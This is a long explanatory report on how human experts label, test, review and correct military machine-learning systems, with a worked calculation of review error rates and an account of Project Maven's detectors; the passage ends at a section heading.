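# Human Judgement in Military AI: How Experts Shape, Check and Sometimes Fail to Correct Machine-Learning Systems

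## Where people enter the making and use of military machine learning

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, so engineers do not have to write them. Armed forces use it largely to process more drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and radar tracks than their people can look at. Much of this software consists of decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations but leave the decision to a person and never control a weapon.

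Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when builders put specialist knowledge into complex decision trees. Machine learning has since moved the work from writing rules towards training on data. Expert knowledge enters a trained model indirectly, through the examples people choose, the labels they assign and the errors they correct, rather than through rules that another expert could read and dispute, as in a decision tree.

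The simplest decision-support systems draw a box on an analyst's screen. Wood and colleagues describe a larger one, MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir. It combines objects detected in imagery with radar, ship-tracking data and social media posts, and can alert staff when a condition they have set is met. Other systems rank courses of action, which are proposed plans that state which forces do what and when. Some nominate targets, meaning they propose a place, object or person to consider for attack. The US military's Maven Smart System does several of these jobs.

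### How a detector learns

To build a detector that marks vehicles in drone video, people draw a box round each vehicle in a large number of still frames and attach a label such as "truck". The program then makes guesses on the same frames. Where a guess differs from the label, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess, and it repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers then run the trained program on new frames, and it produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

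The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aircraft imagery into intelligence, planned in 2024 to spend more than $700 million on data labelling, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, described labelling as the process "where the human actually identifies the object" and passes the answer on in a form the model can use.

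This procedure doesn't teach the program what a truck is for. The program learns whatever patterns in the pixels go along with the label, which may include a shortcut, such as the muddy track under most of the trucks in the collection. A shortcut like this stops working when the pictures change. A difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use, which engineers call a distribution shift, usually lowers accuracy.

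Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested how well a detector trained on uncamouflaged military vehicles recognises camouflaged ones. Working at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they trained it on 360 photographs of 15 vehicle types. They scored it out of 100 on both naming the vehicle correctly and placing a box accurately around it. The detector scored 86.6 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to defeat several kinds of sensor. The camouflaged vehicles mostly remained easy to see, but their types were hard to tell apart, since six of the seven in the camouflage test share a barrel, turret, hull and tracks. The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how a detector would perform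 on a drone's view from above.

Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures brought the score back up to 69.9. This required people who knew which camouflage to expect and could discard generated pictures in which the software had deleted or enlarged a gun barrel. The image software made believable branches and nets from a written description, but not believable multi-spectral covers, probably because few appear in ordinary photo collections. Detection of vehicles under those covers improved only after the researchers supplied 14 real examples.

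### From choosing categories to correcting outputs

Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a NATO conference paper from Britain's defence laboratory, describes human influence on a military system as a repeating cycle that runs from the first requirements through training data, testing and use to debriefing and retraining. For the vehicle detector, a subject-matter expert is needed at several points in this cycle, meaning someone trained in the military task itself, such as an imagery analyst, rather than a software engineer.

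Before labelling starts, someone has to decide whether "truck" is a specific enough label or the detector needs "fuel truck" and "missile launcher". An expert knows which distinctions would change a commander's decision and which ones a camera can capture from its height. *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning Embedded in Aerial Vehicle Imagery* (2025) labels cars in drone images by make and model, which annotators struggle to tell from overhead. The team therefore used video shot from the ground to identify 814 vehicles and applied those labels to more than 16,000 overhead samples. Without the ground video, the labels would have been partly guesses, and the model would have learned them. A list of vehicle shapes can't settle harder distinctions, such as telling combatants from non-combatants, which Whitworth said is among the hardest things in targeting.

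Even simple categories such as "grass" and "underbrush" need someone to decide where one ends and the other begins. For *AGT-CV* (2026), a dataset for teams of drones and ground robots, a lead annotator made that decision and then reviewed every annotation.

Labelling draws on expert knowledge, though buyers have sometimes treated it as clerical work. The Intercept (2019) reported that crowd workers on sites that paid as little as $1 an hour produced early image labels for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, without knowing what the labels were for. Unlike a crowd worker, an analyst knows what a launcher looks like with its tube lowered, which vehicles usually travel together, and how haze or a low sun changes an outline.

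*Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually good figures on how much checking labels need, though for storm and fire damage to buildings, not for military vehicles. Its 187 annotators, nearly all school pupils with about seven minutes of instruction, labelled 74,128 views of buildings. One reviewer then checked each image, and a committee checked the result. The committee still changed 6.85% of labels on drone images, 14.05% on images from crewed aircraft and 20.86% on satellite images. Most of these changes were to labels the reviewer had left alone. When the reviewer had altered a label, the committee usually agreed (83.0% of the time for images from crewed aircraft, 77.2% for satellite images).

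Nobody visited the buildings, so the committee's verdict is only the best answer available. The three sets of images also covered different disasters and had different annotators, so blur may not explain the whole difference. But the reviewers, like an analyst checking a detector, had to approve or correct somebody else's answer, and they typically failed by leaving answers that looked wrong unchanged. Review by a single expert does not reliably fix this either. Manzini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 25 annotators in which a majority vote did better than independent expert review.

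Testing draws on a different kind of knowledge, about where the system will be used and how an enemy will try to defeat it. TNO's detector looked excellent until somebody tested it on camouflage. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, criticise KIIT-MiTA, an existing collection of drone images of military scenes, for leaving out real conditions such as low visibility. A high score on such a collection would not show whether a detector works in fog. An engineer can run the test, but someone who knows the theatre has to identify the conditions it leaves out.

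Once the detector is in use, the analyst's advantage over it comes mostly from memory and other sources. Whitworth described warning as first establishing a baseline of the objects and behaviour that are usual in a place, then spotting a departure from it. A single frame does not show that baseline, but the analyst may know that the same convoy passes every Thursday, or that a friendly unit moved into the wood overnight.

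The expert's job also changes at this point, from doing the task to overseeing it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had psychologists and computer scientists check exam answers that a language model had graded. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They knew the subject well enough, but lacked time and some idea of where the system tended to go wrong.

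Corrections can then go back into training. The *AGT-CV* team corrected a first batch of machine-made labels and retrained the labelling model on it, and the next batch needed less work. Corrections have to cover both false detections and missed objects. Volunteers on *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles in traffic-camera images, removed false detections and added vehicles that the model had missed. If an analyst only accepts or rejects the boxes on the screen, the missed vehicles never reach the training set. C4ISRNET (2018) reported that Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then deputy chief of Project Maven, compared a newly fielded algorithm to a young airman on the first day of work, who needs a while to understand the mission and the area. The comparison is only partly apt because a model, unlike an airman, changes only if somebody records the correction, retrains it and then tests it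 again.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe these arrangements by where the person sits relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act on an output until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system acts with nobody approving or watching.

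*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US Department of Defense should stop judging AI by whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, first objects that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrases also set no minimum for what the person does. The Army's C-RAM gun detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down after an operator presses a button to authorise it. A former operator said the time available to do this approaches the limits of human reaction, yet the person pressing the button counts as "in the loop" just as much as an officer who has an afternoon to read a file.

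DiNapoli adds that talk of the loop distracts from design and testing. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker off Singapore in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy first blamed the crew. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli also objects that the vocabulary places people around a machine that ought to be subordinate to them. He proposes instead to call control meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

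Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, reach a similar view from computing research. They point out that the loop in "human in the loop" comes from robotics, where signals run from sensors to an operator and commands run back to the motors. Most decision systems have no such return path. They accept that there is a real loop when people's feedback retrains a model, but this improves the model and does not provide oversight of it. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human takes part in training or in decisions, and, if in decisions, what evidence shows any effect. The question is useful for the vehicle detector because a thousand analysts may have corrected its labels even if nobody is in a position to stop a bad nomination.

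The phrase keeps some use where the decision is specified. DiNapoli himself allows that it may describe a single, well-defined decision cycle, and US policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons speaks of human judgement instead. Outside such cases the critics seem right, and better checklists exist. Boardman and McNeish list six things a person can have more or less of:

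- freedom of choice
- the ability to change what the system does
- time
- an understanding of the situation
- an understanding of the system
- the ability to predict its behaviour

Drawing on earlier work, Faas and colleagues add that the person must be in a fit state, neither exhausted nor drunk, and must want to do the job properly. An analyst with a reject button, 15 seconds and no other source of information can intervene but has very little basis for deciding whether to do so.

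### Two opposite errors

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sets out the standard terms for two ways a reviewer can misjudge a system's output. Automation bias means relying on the output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a detector labels a water tanker "missile launcher" and the analyst passes the label on. Algorithm aversion means rejecting output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the detector correctly marks a launcher under netting and the analyst, who sees only bushes, deletes the mark.

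Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as with the tanker. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when a drone analyst doesn't search the frames where no box appeared. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, so improving a detector can make its reviewer more likely to miss its mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

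A reviewer can avoid both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Overruling the system is not by itself evidence of either, because reviewers are supposed to reject wrong outputs. Judging whether a rejection reflects aversion, or an acceptance reflects bias, requires knowing how reliable the system was and what the reviewer could have known about it.

### Planned and newly found targets

How much time a reviewer has depends a good deal on when the target emerged. US doctrine calls a target deliberate if staff planned for it in advance and dynamic if it emerged during operations. Deliberate targets go through a six-step cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and includes developing the target, matching weapons to it and getting the commander's decision. Dynamic targets also go through six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), but DiNapoli notes that this process is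 abbreviated because there is less time.

The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by whether there is time to put the target into a plan, and warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones. A launcher that has not moved for a month is a dynamic target if a drone first detects it this morning and the strike has to happen by noon. The boundary is loose in practice. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* describes a target that planners had selected, but that a sensor then found and an unassigned aircraft or gun struck. It concludes that the joint definition could fit either process.

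How analysts can check a detector's output depends on whether the target was planned or newly found. US practice includes target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016) sets a separate timeframe for an "expedited" version. For a planned target, an analyst can compare the detection with earlier imagery, ask another agency and wait for a clearer pass. For a newly found one, the detection itself may be most of the evidence. However, a planned target may have changed between vetting and the strike, in which case the drone's current imagery is the better source.

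## How much a human check can correct: a worked calculation

Whether target vetting or any other review step removes errors depends on three rates. Let q be the share of nominations that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, c the share of those wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Of everything that came in, q(1 − c) is wrong and gets through, and (1 − q)(1 − r) is right and gets through. The share of errors among approved nominations is therefore:

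q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

Suppose a system makes 1,000 nominations and 100 of them are wrong, so that q is 10%, and suppose reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones. These numbers are invented and describe no real system. The result then depends on how many wrong nominations the reviewers catch:

| Wrong nominations caught (c) | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Error share after review |
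|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 30% | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| 0% | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

In the last row, review is slightly worse than no review. All 100 wrong nominations got through and the reviewers rejected 45 correct ones, so errors make up a larger share of what remains. Review lowers the error share only if reviewers reject wrong nominations at a higher rate than correct ones (c > r). A reviewer who rejected every twentieth item without looking would leave the share at about 10%. A force therefore can't show that its review works just by showing that analysts reject some nominations.

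The error share also doesn't count the right nominations that reviewers reject. When c is 30%, 70 wrong nominations get through and reviewers reject 45 right ones, for a total of 115 mistakes, compared with 100 without review. Right nominations outnumber wrong ones nine to one here, so reviewers have to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones to reduce the total number of mistakes. Rejecting a right nomination does little harm if someone looks at it again the next day, but the harm may be very large if the target was a launcher about to fire.

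Researchers can measure these rates in medicine because they can compare each answer with a known diagnosis. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The counts imply that they corrected about 66% of its wrong answers but also overturned about 20% of its right ones, so their final accuracy was 77%, lower than the system's own. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a real AI tool that was right 73% of the time. They corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers, about 42%, but overturned only 5.5% of its right ones, and their final accuracy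 was 80%.

The radiologists caught a larger share of the errors but still lowered accuracy, because they overruled the system too often. A targeting staff might judge the same behaviour differently. Where the radiologists ended up agreeing with the system, about 9% of the answers were wrong, compared with 20% of all its answers. If each answer had been a target nomination and each override had removed it from the list, their review would have halved the share of wrong nominations, but it would also have removed a fifth of the correct ones.

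### Errors the reviewer cannot see

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more easily than others. If a detector labels a water tanker "missile launcher", an analyst with a sharp image may notice. But suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks two years after it became a clinic. The system nominates the building because of that entry, and the reviewer checks the same entry and approves. For this error, c is zero, and neither skill nor extra time will raise it while the reviewer consults only that database.

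Suppose half of the 100 wrong nominations in the invented example come from outdated entries like this, and reviewers still catch 80% of the rest. Then 60 wrong nominations get through, and the error share is 6.6% instead of 2.3%. A second, equally skilled reviewer using the same database lowers it only to 6.0%. If all the errors were visible, the second reviewer would lower it to 0.5%, provided the two reviewers' oversights were unrelated. One person with a recent photograph of the building, or a contact who knows the street, could help more than several extra reviewers looking at the same entry.

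Campagner and colleagues prove a similar result. Provided the person never changes an answer that person and machine agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling the machine, and the machine is right more often than wrong when the person gives way. The radiologists failed the first condition, with 202 correct overrides and 238 incorrect ones. When person and machine make the same error, they don't disagree, so the check can't correct it. Campagner and colleagues therefore advise designers to aim for human and machine errors to occur on different cases.

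*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in research, too, human and machine judgements may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. A detector can also make the same errors as its reviewers if the people who supplied its labels had the same training as the reviewers and the same wrong idea of what a launcher looks like.

### Minutes per nomination

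Twenty reviewers working 12 hours have 14,400 minutes between them. That allows 14.4 minutes for each nomination if there are 1,000 to check, or 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break and that one person checks each nomination. If two people have to check each one, the times fall to 7.2 and 1.4 minutes.

In 14 minutes an analyst can call up earlier imagery and perhaps ask another unit, but in less than three the analyst can do little more than look again at the picture the detector has already processed. Time pressure thus tends to remove the independent sources first, which lowers c. If c dropped from 80% to 30% as the load grew from 1,000 to 5,000 nominations, with q still at 10%, wrong nominations approved in a shift would rise from 20 to 350.

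*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related problem with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves and ask a user to approve some of them. The agents produce material faster than users can review it, and users who face repeated approval requests stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people lose reviewing skills when software does most of the work. If so, c could decline over months even at a steady pace. The paper is a position paper, and many of its examples come from programming, so it gives a reason to measure c repeatedly but no estimate of how fast c would fall in a targeting cell.

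### What experiments have found

Experiments outside the military show that human involvement can raise or lower accuracy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

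The average covers opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a nomination. Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, but there were too few results to be confident of any gain.

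Two tasks studied by the same research team show the split. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, it supports using subject-matter experts as reviewers only where they are still better than the system at the specific judgement involved.

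Later work has qualified the average loss but not overturned it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But in October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update to their meta-analysis covering generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and found the loss again. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that also tested AI alone, they fell short of the better performer by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement.

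Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of 30 cases with no practice, which gave people little chance to learn where the AI tended to fail. Studies with feedback reported somewhat better combined performance by people and AI, but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with a gain when participants also got feedback and with a clear loss when they didn't. Perhaps an explanation mainly makes an answer more persuasive until people can check it against results.

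### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested giving reviewers only the cases where the machine is weak, which seems sensible if that is where they add most. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned money for correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

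A first experiment, with 1,501 people who saw the estimate every time, showed where they helped. When GPT-4o gave even odds, participants were right 62% of the time, much better than a coin toss. When it put the probability below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by simply copying it. The researchers then compared several arrangements in a second experiment:

| Who decides | Correct answers |
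|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise, with its estimate | 74.9% |

Splitting the cases by who should handle them produced the best results and accounted for most of the benefit. Once the cases were split, showing people the estimate made no detectable difference.

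Participants gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in the information they found themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Yet they did rely on the AI when deciding how much effort to make, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it gave even odds. This only modestly reduced the quality of the information they found.

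An August 2026 revision of the paper estimates the effect of using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which gets 86.4% of the statements right by itself. The best split would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve on the model alone by less than half a percentage point. If people saw the model's estimate and still decided every case, accuracy would be 83.0%, worse than the model alone but much better than the 74.1% predicted for the same arrangement with GPT-4o. A reviewer can lose part of a model's improvement and still get better results than before, so the 2024 meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. The predictions for Sol assume that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

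### From fact-checking to targets

The formula applies to any accept-or-reject review, including a military one. Military reviewers would probably also reduce their effort, since even people paid for accuracy did so. It is less certain that they would be overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their amateurs with professional radiologists in an earlier study, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Imagery analysts may be more like the radiologists, in which case the remedy would be to teach them how reliable the system is rather than to correct their view of their own ability.

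Letting the machine handle high-confidence cases is poorly suited to military targeting, although it would save a lot of time. If people had to check only 45.5% of 5,000 nominations, they would have 6.3 minutes for each instead of 2.9. But the clinic listed as a barracks could produce a high-confidence nomination, which would then reach approval without anyone looking at it. The method also depends on calibrated estimates. A fact-checking service can recalibrate against known answers and keep up if conditions change slowly, but an enemy can change conditions overnight by introducing new camouflage.

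Military reviewers also have difficulty learning from results. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning, and an analyst may wait weeks to find out what was in a building, or never find out.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of success here too, because a missed truck and a bombed clinic each count as one mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues say that a person may be worth including, even where AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents rare but very serious errors. Where law or policy forbids the machine to decide alone, it is more useful to compare people working with AI to people working without it, and those working with AI usually do better.

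A force would most need to know its own c, but ordinary operations don't reveal it because nobody has a list of the wrong nominations. Even the fact-checkers' answer key was imperfect: when Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 reflected a wrong or ambiguous key. During exercises, a force could slip nominations it knows to be false into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch, but this would measure c only for the kinds of error somebody had thought to plant.

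## Project Maven: how analysts' labels and corrections shape a detection system

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017. From the start, its staff struggled to say how accurate their detectors were, partly because they had no figure for how well human analysts did the same job, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told The Wire China. Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) is the fullest public account of the programme. For about a year she spoke every Friday to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021. The programme's budget is classified, and Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that it has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who built, sold or used the system, and few of the numbers come with a description of the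 test that produced them.

### Detectors and the platform that displays them

Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the scale with a 2022 estimate from Maxar, a commercial satellite company. Maxar's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022), the original plan for Maven was for software to make a first pass over drone video that teams of three analysts had been searching themselves. The analysts could then spend more time confirming what the software had highlighted.

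To win approval, a colleague of Cukor's paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. In the demonstration, Kraus writes, a white dot appeared whenever a particular kind of object came into view. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, and he approved the project.

The name Maven now covers both the detectors and the software that displays their output. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others supplied detectors, which marked objects in drone video and later in satellite images too. Early users saw these marks in the viewing software they already had. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organisations on a separate display, and Palantir's version became Maven Smart System. It shows the detectors' marks on a map along with radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. CSIS reports that the version at US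 Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced Maven's computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences. A March 2026 memo moved oversight of the platform entirely to that office.

A detector's accuracy figure therefore does not measure the accuracy of the platform's target nominations. Relabelling images would not correct an outdated database entry, such as the one in the earlier example that still listed a clinic as a barracks.

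### Choosing the categories and labelling the footage

One of the project's first tasks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was to build partnerships with AI specialists and with the department's own drone-sensor analysts. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first detector the team fielded looked for people, vehicles and different types of building. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said the models could at first recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit.

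The categories later proved too broad for some jobs. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine the detectors couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for battle damage assessment, the check of what a strike has destroyed.

Labelling went badly at first. The team had access to several years of old video stored in cupboards, but couldn't make it work with current systems, so they had to persuade other parts of the military to supply new footage. Their first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, whose work wasn't good or consistent enough. The volunteers sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with mixed results.

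The volunteers' failure complicates the case for expert labelling. The crowd workers on Project Maven, described in the first section, didn't know what their labels were for. The volunteers presumably had a better idea, but serving in the military does not make someone an imagery analyst, and even an analyst may become careless after labelling a thousand trucks. Inconsistent labels also make training less effective. If one person draws the box round a truck and its trailer and another draws it round the truck alone, the program is trained on conflicting examples.

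The volume of work also makes it hard to reserve labelling for experts. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the NGA (2024) invited bids for a labelling contract, it called the work its largest labelling effort to date and said that Maven's computer-vision algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling". In September 2025 it awarded the contract, for up to seven years, to a five-year-old company, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

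Sometimes the team had no data to label. When it tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission, because nobody had asked the crews to keep the recordings. The project obtained such data only after some resistance from the navy, and added pictures from port cameras, buoys and dhows.

### Why operators switched it off, and what brought them back

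Cukor chose to put minimally tested software into real operations. Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* reports that he argued this was the only way to improve the software and to build users' trust and skill. The first trials at least produced complaints that might not have come up in a laboratory.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson described an early trial at a base in Somalia. The software assessed each video frame separately, so when it found an object in one frame and missed it in the next, the mark on the screen flickered. It also marked everything, whether or not the analysts cared about it. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. The project then sent someone who understood the work of monitoring drone video. That person worked alongside the analysts as free labour, persuaded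 them to try the software again and helped adjust the display.

One question in the trial was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a filled blob. A blob could hide something the person was carrying on their shoulder, such as a weapon. The choice can determine whether an analyst can check the detector's answer, though it doesn't affect the detector's accuracy score. This kind of correction to the display was perhaps the most useful that experts made in the trial, and it required no retraining.

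The analysts changed their minds after some successes. During a live US raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. On another occasion, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view, and the analyst took 40 seconds to see him. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the team ran Maven on the same video, it found the man in less than a second. That test shows how a detector can help a tired or busy observer, but it used only one recording, and a program that marked nearly everything would also have found the shepherd quickly.

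Published accounts of the early accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reports about 80% after a week of combat trials that began in December 2017. Kraus, summarising Manson, says that more than half of the detections were wrong even after the success in the bushes. The two figures may describe different software or different places, but both could be true of a single detector. Suppose a video contains 100 real objects, and the detector marks 80 of them plus 100 things that aren't there. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 80%, but its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is only 44% (80 of 180). Precision matters a great deal to analysts, who have to dismiss each false mark, while a commander worried about missed fighters cares more about recall.

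Operators can reasonably reject a flickering display that is wrong more often than right, at least until someone shows which of its marks deserve attention. The fact that some operators unplugged the software is therefore not clear evidence of algorithm aversion.

### What happened away from the desert

The detectors improved in the places where the project had collected its data, which were mostly dry. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson gave The Wire China a similar figure, "30 percent accuracy or lower", and said the objects were different too.

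After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven had to detect Russian tanks in snow, and its detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, had sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian armour on the road to Kyiv, and asked the companies for better algorithms. Manson said in a published conversation, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), that retraining happened overnight, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts are plausible, since one night's retraining may fix only one fault. According to Kraus, by May the corps was frequently passing Ukraine what it called "points of interest", usually with a location, elevation and time. It passed 70 on some days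 and 267 on its record day.

This is a clear case of distribution shift. Before retraining could help, someone had to notice the failure, know which new pictures were needed and get them labelled. More data from Afghanistan would probably have achieved little. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to two dozen for use in Ukraine, which suggests that few of them suited the theatre.

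The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report and are repeated in Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Distribution shift is a likely cause of the fall, but probably not the only one. Training on snowy pictures can teach a detector what a snow-covered tank looks like, but it can't help when cloud hides the tank from the camera. Analysts would also do worse under cloud, so comparing the detector's score in bad conditions with the analysts' overall 84% exaggerates the difference between them.

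These figures are now old, though Air Force Times still relied on them in March 2026. Later evidence is patchier. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. Over a 20-by-20-kilometre area of countryside, that would be 4,000 incorrect detections. An analyst who needed five seconds to dismiss each one would spend more than five and a half hours on them. Analysts can filter detections by object type or confidence, but filters also remove some real objects.

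The project has collected an enormous number of pictures of Chinese vessels since 2023, and staff have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a detector recognising a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt ship tracking.

The NGA has also tried to set standards for how developers build and test such models. In September 2024, it announced an accreditation pilot that evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures (NGA, 2024). Whitworth, then the agency's director, told reporters that the pilot should assure anyone who touches the agency's code that "we're staying principled", according to Federal News Network (2024). Accreditation of this kind could reveal that a test set has no snow in it, but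 it can't guarantee how well a model will perform in the next theatre, where the enemy may have equipment that nobody has photographed. Users therefore still need a way to report failures and get them fixed.

### Twenty people and two thousand

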